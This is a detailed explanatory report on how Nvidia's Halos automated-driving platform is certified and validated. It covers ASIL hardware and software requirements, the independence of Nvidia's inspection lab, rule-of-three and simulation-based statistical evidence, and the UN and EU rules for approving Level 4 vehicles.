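| Level 4 safety management planning and validation strategy | TÜV Rheinland | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Assessed | June 2026 |
| Halos OS and Thor for robots | TÜV Rheinland | Functional safety | Inspection under way | June 2026 |

The certificate for Nvidia's development processes shows that they meet the requirements for ASIL D, but a team can follow a good process and still make a faulty product. Nvidia's totals combine different kinds of findings. In May 2025 the company advertised more than 30 "safety and cybersecurity certificates", and a year later it gave the same figure for "certificates and assessment reports".

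The robot version of Halos OS was at an earlier stage in June 2026. GamesBeat reported that TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" it for "certification readiness", which is preparation for a certificate. Nvidia had already listed a TÜV Rheinland inspection report in a February product brief for the same robot platform, but that report may have covered an earlier stage or fewer parts. TÜV Rheinland also inspected the safety concept for a forklift system that loads trailers. This robot work is not evidence about cars, which have different hazards.

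### Which release holds which certificate

Nvidia has changed its wording for the operating system several times. DRIVE OS 5.2 was certified only to ASIL B (Wessling, 2022, *NVIDIA DRIVE OS earns safety certification*; Burke, *Safe Travels*). In April 2023, version 6 was still in development and TÜV SÜD had not yet assessed it.

In January 2025 Nvidia told investors that DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D "pending certification release", and quoted Martin Webhofer, chief executive of TÜV SÜD Rail, as saying that the system conformed "pending final certification activities". Nvidia omitted the qualification when it announced Halos in March, and by May it was writing that TÜV SÜD had "certified" DriveOS 6.0. TÜV SÜD therefore probably issued the certificate between January and May 2025.

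The 2026 descriptions are broader. In June Nvidia called Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards", without naming a version. Nvidia's developer page has the most precise wording, which limits the certificate to "QNX safety configurations".

Hyperion 10, the Level 4 platform, uses Thor chips, and the Thor developer kit comes with DriveOS 7, according to Nvidia's *Take It for a Spin*. Nvidia describes the kit's DriveOS software as "safety certifiable", which means that it could earn a certificate, not that it has one. Version 7 on Thor needs fresh evidence because it is a new major version and because an operating system's lowest layers work directly with the chip. The public record supports an ASIL B certificate for version 5.2 and an ASIL D certificate for version 6.0 with QNX, but it does not establish one for version 7 on Thor. Carmakers may have seen such a certificate, and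 GamesBeat's mention of a certified Halos Core might refer to it, or to version 6.0 under its new name.

Nvidia's descriptions of Thor itself also vary. It tells car developers that the chip "supports up to" ASIL D uses. It is more exact in a June 2026 brief for robot makers, where it rates its development process for the chip at ASIL D but the chip's protection against random hardware faults at ASIL B. Orin has the same two ratings. These statements are compatible because ISO 26262 treats random faults and design mistakes separately.

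### What ASIL D demands of hardware

A random hardware fault, such as a worn connection or a flipped bit, is one that occurs in a correctly designed part. ISO 26262 sets three numerical targets for such faults. The targets are recommendations for ASIL B and requirements for ASIL C and D.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
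| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous random failures per hour | under 10⁻⁷ | under 10⁻⁷ | under 10⁻⁸ |

The single-point fault metric measures how much of the hardware's failure rate the design keeps from causing danger directly:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that directly cause danger) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware)

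Suppose the safety-related hardware in a computer develops 500 faults per billion hours. Under ASIL D, at most five of them may lead directly to danger, for example because no check covers the part or the check misses that kind of fault. Five per billion hours is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, half the hourly limit for ASIL D. ASIL B allows up to 50, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the hourly limit for ASIL B but five times the limit for ASIL D.

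A latent fault stays hidden and does no harm until another fault occurs. If the circuit that corrects memory errors breaks, the car drives normally until a bit flips and goes uncorrected. In the example, ASIL D allows at most a tenth of the other 495 faults to stay hidden. Engineers use self-tests to look for latent faults, and Nvidia says Thor can test logic and memory across the whole chip.

The last target, one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D, is the strictest in practice. It applies to all the hardware behind a safety goal, including sensors, computers and brakes, so the main chip can account for only part of that failure rate.

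These metrics measure the share of dangerous faults that the design controls, which Nvidia's count of 22,000 monitors does not. Thor's ASIL B grade corresponds to a target of 90 per cent, compared with 99 for ASIL D. A carmaker can still use the chip for an ASIL D goal by adding a second part that catches what the chip misses. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B parts if the parts are sufficiently independent, but the complete system must still meet the ASIL D hardware targets. Nvidia suggests pairs within the chip, such as the GPU with the CPU, or the main CPU with the safety island. Whether a pair is independent enough depends on what the two parts share, as with the two computers in Hyperion.

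### What ASIL D demands of software

ISO 26262 controls how people write and test software. It sets no failure rate for software, because software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. At ASIL D, engineers have to trace each safety requirement through the design and code to a test, follow strict coding rules, analyse the code for errors, and inject faults to see how the software responds. People outside the development team's line of management have to confirm the most important work.

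The standard also calls for more thorough tests of the code at higher ASILs. Take the rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the path and the car is moving". A single test with both conditions true runs the braking command. Adding a second test in which the car does not brake covers both outcomes. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends a stronger criterion, under which tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the pedestrian absent, and one with only the car's motion absent.

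This method works poorly for a neural network. The program that runs one consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so one camera image may exercise almost every line of code, whether or not it shows a wheelchair. The network's output depends on billions of parameters, and code coverage does not measure whether those parameters are good.

The hardware metrics have the same gap. Suppose a driving model plans a dangerous path once every 10,000 hours because it fails to recognise a person, while the chip performs every calculation correctly. That rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is ten thousand times the ASIL D limit for hardware failures, but it doesn't affect any of the three metrics because no hardware has failed.

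### How ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 approach the gap

ISO 21448 analyzes situations instead of faults. It sorts them by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Low sun behind a pedestrian, for example, is an unknown hazardous situation until engineers find it. They can then add radar, retrain the detector or exclude those conditions from the ODD, and measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to keep searching for situations that nobody has thought of.

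The developer has to define what "acceptable" means. As an illustration for Level 4, Topan and colleagues propose at most one camera perception error relevant to lane changes per 10,000 hours. Such an error need not cause an accident, so the figure isn't comparable with the fatality target. But it does address how well the software perceives, which an ASIL does not. Another company could choose a different figure and still follow the standard.

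ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to apply such a target when training a model. In the wheelchair example, engineers would turn "do not hit people" into a required detection rate for wheelchair users at given distances and in given light. They would then specify how many wheelchair users the training data must include, keep separate data for testing, and explain why good test results should hold on the road. After release, they would watch for cases missing from the data. This standard has no universal pass mark either, and neither document grades models from A to D.

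Of the announced findings, TÜV Rheinland's assessment of Nvidia's Level 4 system is the most relevant to this problem because it used both standards. It covered safety management planning and the strategy for verification and validation. Such a review can reveal a missing activity before Nvidia spends years collecting the wrong evidence. It cannot establish how well the car drives, because a plan to measure how often the system fails to detect pedestrians does not include the result. The January 2025 assessment covered only the parts of a driver-supervised system that do not depend on the carmaker.

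### Safety elements out of context

Nvidia sells chips and software to many carmakers, so it cannot know every vehicle in which they will run. ISO 26262 provides for this with the "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops for an assumed use. TÜV SÜD assessed the Orin chip in this way, according to *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, a post on a robotics forum. The process has four steps:

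1. The supplier assumes what the component will do in a vehicle, which ASIL it will need and what the rest of the vehicle will provide.
2. It develops the component to meet those assumptions and lists them in a safety manual.
3. The examiner checks the component against the standard under the same assumptions.
4. The vehicle maker analyses the hazards of the real vehicle and compares the results with the manual. If an assumption does not hold, somebody has to change the vehicle or the component, or show that the difference is harmless.

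The last step can determine whether a certificate is meaningful for a particular car. Suppose the manual includes the assumption that the steering will stop responding to a faulty computer within a fifth of a second. If the faulty command pushes the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the car drifts 6 centimetres in that time. If the same certified computer is in a car whose steering takes a full second, that car drifts 1.5 metres and may be in the next lane.

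A maker that runs another company's driving model on Halos OS has more to check. PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, is an intermediate case. AutoConnectedCar's *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026) reports that PlusAI has compressed a 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo model into a model of its own with 0.5 billion, and is building Level 4 lorries with Thor and DriveOS. Wayve and Autobrains supply models that do not come from Alpamayo at all. For such a vehicle, Nvidia's existing evidence would carry over unevenly:

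| Evidence | Use in a vehicle with another company's model |
|---|---|
| ASIL D certificate for DriveOS 6.0 | Applies if the vehicle uses that version with QNX and satisfies the safety manual |
| Certified support for CUDA and TensorRT | Applies to the functions it covers; the maker needs its own evidence for any special GPU code |
| Tests of Nvidia's guardrails with Alpamayo | Of limited use, since the new model may make different mistakes |
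| TÜV Rheinland's Level 4 assessment | Does not apply, because it covers Nvidia's own driving system |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 evidence for the model | The maker and the model's developer have to produce it |

These entries follow from what each finding covers, not from a published rule. The maker would also have to show that the new model cannot delay or corrupt the safety functions that share its chip. The hypervisor's partitions help with that if the maker configures them as the manual requires.

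### The Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab

Nvidia runs an inspection lab to check whether its partners have made such connections correctly. It launched the lab in January 2025 as the DRIVE AI Systems Inspection Lab, with the car-parts maker Continental and Sony's image-sensor business among the first participants. By June 2026 the lab had 43 members, of which 16 worked on autonomous vehicles, 23 on robots and four on both. Membership means only that a company has joined the programme, not that its product has passed.

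Nvidia's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the procedure. The lab first gives the customer detailed checklists. A series of audits follows, each ending with a list of unresolved points, and the lab then issues an inspection report. A product that passes also receives an inspection certificate and may be called "Halos Certified". The label applies only to the product and requirements that the lab inspected, and certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment".

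The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that checks the competence of inspectors, has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. In June 2025, ANAB extended the scope beyond vehicles to robots, industrial machines and farm machinery (ANAB, 2025). The current accreditation expires on 2 January 2027.

The scope in ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists "review of documentation" as the lab's method in every category, so the accreditation does not cover driving a car or testing a sensor in the rain. Nvidia said at the launch that it expected to add testing. For functional safety, the lab compares a partner's documents with Nvidia's own safety manuals and integration requirements, which follow parts of ISO 26262. The scope does not include part 3 of that standard, under which a vehicle maker analyses hazards and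 assigns each one an ASIL. It also does not include UL 4600, the standard for the overall safety case.

A radar supplier's lab certificate is therefore good evidence that the radar's documented design meets Nvidia's requirements for connecting it to the platform. This is useful because mistakes often occur where two companies' products connect. But the certificate does not show that a robotaxi with this radar will detect enough pedestrians.

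### Whether the lab is independent

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the products its lab inspects, because each certified sensor or control unit is easier to combine with Nvidia's platform and makes the platform more attractive. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, presents the programme as a way for a company that makes no robots to become central to the robot industry. The same reasoning applies to cars.

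ANAB classifies the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body, although Nvidia describes the lab's work as "independent inspection". Under ISO/IEC 17020, a Type A body is a third party with no role in designing, making or supplying the kind of product it inspects, while a Type C body may belong to a company that has such a role. A Type C body must separate responsibility for inspection from the company's other work, and the same person may not design and inspect an item. The lab can therefore be impartial in the sense of applying the same checklist to every partner, but it is not independent of Nvidia.

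Accreditation still has some value. Doug Leonard, ANAB's executive director, argues in ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) that safety evaluation carries weight only if the evaluators can demonstrate "competence and impartiality". ANAB examined the lab against a recognised standard, which is more than most suppliers offer when they approve a partner's product. Nvidia also knows its chips better than any outsider, and it would suffer if a badly connected sensor caused a car using its technology to crash. The lab inspects partners' products, while TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland examine Nvidia's.

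A mistake in Nvidia's own requirements is a harder problem. If the integration manual does not require a radar to report when mud has blocked it, a radar without that function will pass even an honest and careful inspection. An outside certifier could find the omission by starting from the vehicle's hazards and asking what happens when the radar is blocked, but it may never ask if it starts from the lab's certificate.

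The value of the outside check therefore depends on how much of the work the certifiers repeat. GamesBeat reports that six of them, including TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the lab as part of their certification process. Their statements, which Nvidia quotes, differ in strength. TÜV Rheinland expects the lab's reports to provide "valuable insights", UL Solutions intends to "harmonize testing activities and reports", and the Swiss certifier CertX speaks of "recognizing the inspection reports". None of them promises to accept a report without further checks. But Nvidia advertises that partners save time and money because they "don't need to reevaluate the platform from scratch", and some of those savings must come from work the certifier does not repeat.

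TÜV Rheinland has assessed Nvidia's Level 4 plans, worked with Nvidia on the evaluation workflows in Halos SAFE, and may certify products that already have a certificate from Nvidia's lab. Testing companies often take on several such roles and have rules for keeping them separate. Even so, an error in the shared method could pass through all three stages, because later reviewers might rely on the same assumption as earlier ones. A certifier that had no part in developing the method would be more likely to question it.

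## Statistical evidence from simulation and recorded driving

Nvidia uses the Halos Safety Evaluation Framework (SEF) to estimate how often a car running Halos OS drives dangerously, which none of these certificates measures. The framework uses recorded driving and simulation to produce failure rates with a stated level of confidence.

### The fatality target and the rule of three

Topan and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one death per 1 million to 10 million hours of driving, depending on the region. This average includes drunk drivers, so a car that only matched it would be less safe than a sober driver. To allow for this and other uncertainties, developers often set a target about ten times stricter, at one death per 10 million to 100 million hours. Topan and colleagues note that the right target is open to debate and use theirs to illustrate how much evidence a developer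 needs.

Suppose that fatal failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). A clean record is convincing only if a car that misses the target would be unlikely to achieve it. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5 per cent, then:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and T ≈ 3/λ

Under the rule of three, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car meets a target for average hours between failures, engineers need about three times that many hours without a failure.

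| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 20,000 hours | 60,000 | 3 days |
| One failure in 10 million hours | 30 million | 4 years |
| One failure in 100 million hours | 300 million | 41 years |

Any failure makes the test longer. Showing that a car meets the 20,000-hour target takes about 95,000 hours with one failure and 126,000 with two. A car also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 40,000 hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 60,000 hours without a failure. For a car that fails once in 200,000 hours, the chance is 74 per cent.

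The example requirements in the June brief concern events that are far more common than deaths, such as dangerous conflicts at intersections. These events are practical to measure, but they provide only indirect evidence that a car meets the fatality target. A car that has one serious conflict in 20,000 hours can meet the target of one death in 10 million hours only if at most one in 500 of those conflicts is fatal. For the stricter target, the limit is one in 5,000. Topan and colleagues do not estimate what share of serious conflicts are fatal.

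### Nvidia's intersection example

The brief's main example is an unprotected intersection, where no signal holds back conflicting traffic. The car must avoid collisions there that may cause serious injury, and it may have at most one conflict per 20,000 hours that people could not generally control. This requirement is for an "L2++" system, the industry term for advanced driver assistance that a person still supervises. A robotaxi has no driver to control a conflict, so more of its conflicts would count as failures.

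By the rule of three, engineers need 60,000 hours of driving. The recordings have to match the mix of roads and conditions that customers will encounter, since a collection made mostly on motorways provides little evidence about intersections. Software and human reviewers then label the road users, lanes and weather. In 2026 Nvidia publicly released 1,700 hours of labelled driving. A system that handled all of it without a failure would have demonstrated only that it fails no more than about once in 570 hours.

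Most of the 60,000 hours contain no unprotected intersections, so engineers can leave those hours out of the simulation. If a car crosses two such intersections an hour and each crossing takes 15 seconds, the recordings contain 120,000 crossings lasting 500 hours in total. Simulating those 500 hours tests the intersection requirement as well as simulating all 60,000 would, if the selection includes every crossing. Nvidia's search tool can find recordings of similar traffic situations, and it can also search by tags such as weather. If engineers find too few examples of some kind of intersection, they send the fleet out to record more.

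Recorded driving will still lack some foreseeable dangers. Engineers add them by altering real recordings, for example by changing the car's approach speed, delaying a crossing vehicle or adding a lorry that blocks the view. The tool Cosmos Transfer can add rain, snow or wildfire smoke. The company prefers altering recordings to inventing whole scenes, although 凤凰网 reports that new versions of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano model can generate synthetic camera and lidar data.

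Altered scenes need careful statistical handling because they don't occur at their natural frequency. Suppose the car crashes in 1 per cent of simulated encounters with a hidden crossing vehicle. If such an encounter happens once in 5,000 hours of real driving, it adds one crash in 500,000 hours. If it happens once in 100 hours, it adds one crash in 10,000 hours, which is already twice the rate the requirement allows. Simulation can estimate the 1 per cent, but the frequency of encounters has to be measured in real traffic. Topan and colleagues therefore base the statistical claim on real recordings and use altered ones to cover rare cases.

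The software under test then drives through the selected scenes in a closed-loop simulation. Its steering and braking move the simulated car, other road users react, and the simulator produces new sensor data for the next moment. An automated analyser flags collisions of severity S2 or worse, which could cause at least severe injuries. This differs slightly from the requirement, which counts conflicts and so includes very near misses. People then review the flagged events and discard false alarms, and the confirmed failures count towards the reported rate.

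### When a replayed recording is enough

False emergency braking, or "ghost braking", is much easier to test. The brief's example target is one false activation at high speed in 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. Engineers can feed recorded sensor data to the software and count how often it tries to brake unnecessarily. This is called open-loop testing because the software's commands don't affect the data it receives next.

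Replay works here because the test ends as soon as the software triggers the brakes, but the outcome at an intersection depends on what happens afterwards. If the recorded car crossed at 10 metres per second and the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared, after two seconds the car should be 8 metres behind its recorded position. The recording still shows the view from that recorded position, so the software is reacting to images that its cameras could not have taken. Other drivers in the recording also behave as if the car had not braked.

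### NuRec and the realism check

Nvidia's most advanced simulators use NuRec to reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions, so they can render what the cameras would have seen from a position the car never occupied. Methods of this kind adjust a digital model of the scene until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. Engineers can also insert a new vehicle while keeping the rest of the street close to its real appearance, which matters because a perception network may behave differently on images that look like a video game.

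The reconstruction is likely to be best near the original route. The cameras recorded the view from 8 metres further back in the same lane as the car approached, but if the simulated car swerves into the next lane, the simulator may have to show the side of a parked van that no camera recorded. NuRec also supplies only the appearance of the scene. A separate model of human behaviour determines whether an oncoming driver slows down for the car, and a mistake in that model could make the simulation show a near miss where there would really be a crash.

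To measure a simulator's realism, engineers rerun a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the real and simulated results comes from the simulator. For example, if the real car passed a cyclist at 1.5 metres and the simulated car passes at 1.1, the simulator is off by 40 centimetres in that scene. Topan and colleagues recommend repeating this check throughout development and recording the gap separately for each safety claim, since a simulator may be good enough for motorway braking but not for intersections. They take the structure of their wider argument for a simulator's credibility from UN rules on virtual testing.

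Comparing simulated drives with real ones is least informative for the scenes that matter most. When a simulated car swerves to avoid a lorry inserted into the scene, there is no real drive to compare it with. Recordings also contain very few crashes, so good agreement in ordinary traffic is only indirect evidence that the simulator models crashes accurately. Tests with dummies on a closed course could provide some of the missing comparisons.

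### Sim2Val

Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the amount of real driving that engineers need. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper mostly by Nvidia researchers, do this with an established statistical technique called control variates. They simulate the same episodes that a car drove on real roads, and then many more episodes for which they have only simulated results. The estimate of real performance is:

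average real result − β × (average simulated result for the real drives − average simulated result for the extra drives)

The factor β depends on how strongly real and simulated results are correlated. If the 138 real drives had unusually light traffic, their simulated versions will show larger gaps to other cars than the extra simulations do, and the formula lowers the estimate to correct for this. A simulator that overstates every gap by a metre does not change the estimate, because the error is in both simulated averages and cancels out.

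The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With n real drives and k extra simulations, the best choice of β reduces the variance of the estimate by this share:

ρ² × k / (k + n)

The correlation was above 0.9 in the test with real cars. Luo and colleagues do not name the internal simulator they used, but it reconstructs recorded scenes, as NuRec does.

| Situation and measurement | Real drives | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance |
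|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curved roads, closest distance to another vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curved roads, distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

The real drives alone gave an average closest distance at intersections of 10.6 metres, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2 metres. Adding the simulations changed the average to 9.6 metres and reduced the margin of error to 0.8 metres. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives, almost six times as many as were used.

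The benefit shrinks when the simulator predicts reality poorly. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed. Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6 per cent, partly because the data used for training could no longer be used in the estimate. In a test on the nuPlan driving dataset, they used open-loop results to predict closed-loop ones, which take more computation to produce. At intersections the variance fell by up to 22 per cent, or 35 per cent with a trained model. Both sets of results were simulated, so this test doesn't show how well the method would work with data from real roads.

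Sim2Val estimates averages, while the fatality target concerns extremely rare events. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, all the real results are zero, so the simulator has no variation to predict. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that safety validation also requires other methods for rare events and known kinds of failure. Even if the sixfold reduction applied to fatal crashes, 41 years of driving would still become about seven.

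### Errors in labels and sampling

An analyser can count a collision with a cyclist only if its data includes the cyclist. Topan and colleagues warn that a systematic error in automatic lane labels can bias the final result, and their answer is to measure each tool's precision (how many of its labels are right) and recall (how much of what is really there it labels). If the whole process detects a share r of the real failures, the rule of three becomes:

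T ≈ 3 / (λr)

If r is one half, the intersection test needs 120,000 hours instead of 60,000. This correction works only if the missed failures are a random sample. If the labels omit every wheelchair user, extra driving will not reveal that the car doesn't brake for them. Labels from a different sensor can help. 凤凰网 reports that a new Nvidia tool, Foundation4D, labels multi-camera video without lidar, which makes more recordings usable but removes one independent check on what the cameras missed.

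Unrepresentative data has a similar effect. If unprotected intersections are half as common in the recordings as in the city where the car will operate, 60,000 recorded hours provide only as much evidence as 30,000 hours in that city. Even a representative collection may include few hours of some conditions. If it rains in 1 per cent of the recorded hours, only 600 hours include rain. If no failure occurs in those 600 hours, they support a claim of no more than one failure in 200 hours of rain.

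Nvidia plans for such gaps by comparing the data with the intended use before release and checking the assumptions against customers' driving afterwards. A new service may have to repeat this work. The ride-hailing company Bolt, for example, plans to start recording in Madrid in 2027, subject to regulatory approval, with Germany as a priority for later deployment. Recordings from Madrid would contain little of the snow that cars encounter in a Bavarian winter.

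When a rate is too high, Topan and colleagues suggest improving the product or limiting where it operates, for instance by asking the driver to take over at difficult intersections. A robotaxi operator would have to exclude those intersections from the operational design domain.

### Software updates and reused test data

Retraining can change a model's behaviour, so 60,000 hours on the road are evidence only about the software version that drove them. Nvidia therefore keeps the recordings and reruns them with the new version, which can avoid a great deal of driving. In SEF, the driving software, simulator and analyser connect through standard interfaces, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. 凤凰网 reports that Porsche is leading work on a similar process for the Volkswagen Group, and that Nvidia expects this process to cut repeated tests in real cars by up to 90 per cent.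 That figure does not measure how many failures the remaining road tests would miss.

Reusing the same recordings creates another problem. Suppose that a version fails five times in the 60,000 hours. Engineers fix the five failures, rerun the recordings and find no failures. The rule of three no longer applies, because they have adjusted the software to these recordings. They need fresh recordings to find out whether they have fixed the general weakness or only those five cases. Topan and colleagues list this risk, called overfitting, among the problems that SEF has to handle, but they describe no specific procedure for it, such as testing on recordings that developers never see.

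Customer driving provides new data on a much larger scale. Bolt plans to deploy at least 25,000 Level 4-capable Lucid cars in Europe. If each car drove 20 hours a day, a fleet of 25,000 would log 300 million hours in about 600 days. But passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated, and software updates during those 600 days would complicate the count. Fleet monitoring can therefore test the prediction that a car is safe, but it cannot replace the evidence a developer needs before release.

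### Risk concentrated on one group

A car can meet its overall safety target and still be unusually dangerous for some people. Topan and colleagues call this risk transfer. They cite an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which an automated car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, one of whom is wearing such a vest. Automated cars reduce the total to 50, but 25 of the victims are wearing vests. Total deaths have halved, but the risk to people in vests has risen 25-fold, so road workers would have good reason to object.

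Nvidia requires engineers to examine how failures are distributed as well as how many there are. Its analysis software lets them trace an overall failure rate back to individual drives, where they might notice, for example, that several victims wore the same clothing. Topan and colleagues do not specify how much extra risk a group may bear or which groups engineers should check.

Rare groups also require more data. If a group accounts for 1 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians, the car needs about 100 times as much ordinary driving to record as many encounters with that group as with pedestrians overall. Engineers can search for relevant recordings or add more people in vests to simulated scenes, but they first have to suspect that vests are a problem. Random sampling may reveal a pattern that nobody suspected if the failures are common enough to show up in the sample.

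### SAFE, its partners and published results

SAFE, the October 2026 version, connects SEF's kinds of evidence through standardised scenarios, tests and performance measures, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架，奔驰、沃尔沃等车企加速布局L3及L4自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. The aim is to let regulators trace the evidence to particular tests. For example, if a company reports one conflict in 20,000 hours, the regulator should be able to identify the recordings, software version and simulator that produced the figure.

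Neither the June brief nor the October announcements include measured results for a Level 4 vehicle. The brief's failure rates are illustrative targets, and its most detailed example is about a car with a supervising driver. Nvidia's page about SAFE has a video demonstrating how engineers test scenarios in simulation. Nvidia and its customers may have unpublished results, but outsiders cannot yet use SEF or SAFE to compare a Hyperion robotaxi with a human driver.

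The announcements give more names of partners than details of their work:

| Partner | Reported contribution |
|---|---|
| dSPACE, IVEX and TÜV Rheinland | Worked with Nvidia on the evaluation workflows |
| 51Sim | Plans to connect SAFE with test scenarios for China's mandatory standards, assessments of simulation credibility and tests in real vehicles |
| AVL and Synopsys | Members of the wider group, as simulation specialists |
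| Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Jaguar Land Rover | Members of the wider group, as carmakers |

51Sim is the only Chinese partner, according to 钛媒体, and had already integrated NuRec into its own simulator in March 2026. According to longform.social's *Nvidia expands Drive Hyperion platform adoption with BYD, Geely, Isuzu, and Nissan*, dSPACE and Foretellix, another simulation company, also support NuRec. Using the same reconstruction software makes it easier for companies to exchange scenes, but an error in the software could affect all their results. Potter does not specify which parts of the workflows dSPACE, IVEX and TÜV Rheinland each developed, or report that TÜV Rheinland has assessed any results produced with those workflows.

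## What regulators require before a Level 4 vehicle may operate

The company that puts a vehicle on the market is responsible for the whole vehicle, and regulators do not approve Halos OS by itself. In many places, other authorities decide where the vehicle may drive without a driver and whether it may carry paying passengers. Nvidia correctly writes that regulators want "proof that the overall system behaves reliably", but it makes only part of that system. The company responsible for the vehicle has to combine Nvidia's certificates, documents and simulation results with other evidence to make the case for the whole vehicle.

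### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, with matching technical requirements for Level 3 and above. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the texts differ in legal force because they belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries, including the EU members and Japan, whose authorities approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and Canada. It is a model that each country can choose whether to copy into its own law. The United States voted for it, according to the session reports in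 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect within about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the text a draft and gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027. No manufacturer can therefore hold an approval under it in December 2026. Individual countries can also decline to apply it.

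The UN texts rely mainly on four kinds of evidence:

- A safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for keeping the vehicle safe from design to scrapping. Auditors examine the company as well as the car.
- A safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD.
- Tests on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation. The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible.
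- Monitoring after release. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD.

The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and did not mandate any technology. A manufacturer can therefore pair a learned model with rule-based guardrails, as Nvidia does, or choose another design, provided it can justify the result.

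This flexibility leaves much to individual authorities' judgement. In May 2026, experts were still discussing whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Guidance on interpreting the texts was also still in draft, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

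The UN texts assume that the software will not change its driving behaviour by learning inside the vehicle, and this limits how developers may use AI. Nvidia's approach fits this assumption because training takes place in the cloud and the car runs a finished model. Every new model reaches the car as a software update, which the manufacturer must control and document.

### Approval in the European Union

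The EU already has binding rules of its own, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, which includes robotaxis, as well as fixed routes and automated parking. The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, which can have a specialist testing organisation do the technical work. Approval has four main parts:

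1. The authority audits the safety management system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
2. The manufacturer describes the ODD, the hardware and software, and how the vehicle responds to faults and difficult conditions.
3. It sets acceptance criteria and shows that the vehicle meets them.
4. The authority conducts or witnesses tests on a track and on the road.

Under the second part, if a vehicle relies on a backup or a different kind of system to handle a fault, the manufacturer must explain how the changeover works, how much redundancy there is, and what its limits are. A carmaker that relied on Nvidia's rule-based stack in this way would have to give the authority the rules for switching to it, which Nvidia has not published.

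For the third part, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that halved total deaths but did worse than human drivers at junctions would fail. The scenario requirement offers some protection against the risk transfer that Topan and colleagues describe, but it does not require a comparison for each group of people. A car that is unusually dangerous to people in high-visibility vests could still pass unless somebody defines a scenario that includes road workers.

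In the physical tests, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. The car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Testers also simulate faults in individual units. If a failure leaves the system unable to drive normally, the car must stop "in the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road, and should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. The robotaxi whose main computer fails in the middle lane may therefore have to reach the hard shoulder, though the wording allows it to stop in the lane if it cannot reach anywhere safer.

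The rules require the system to detect wheelchair users, among other road users, but the minimum collision tests use pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles, cars and various obstacles. Unless an authority adds a wheelchair test, the evidence about wheelchair users has to come from the manufacturer's own validation.

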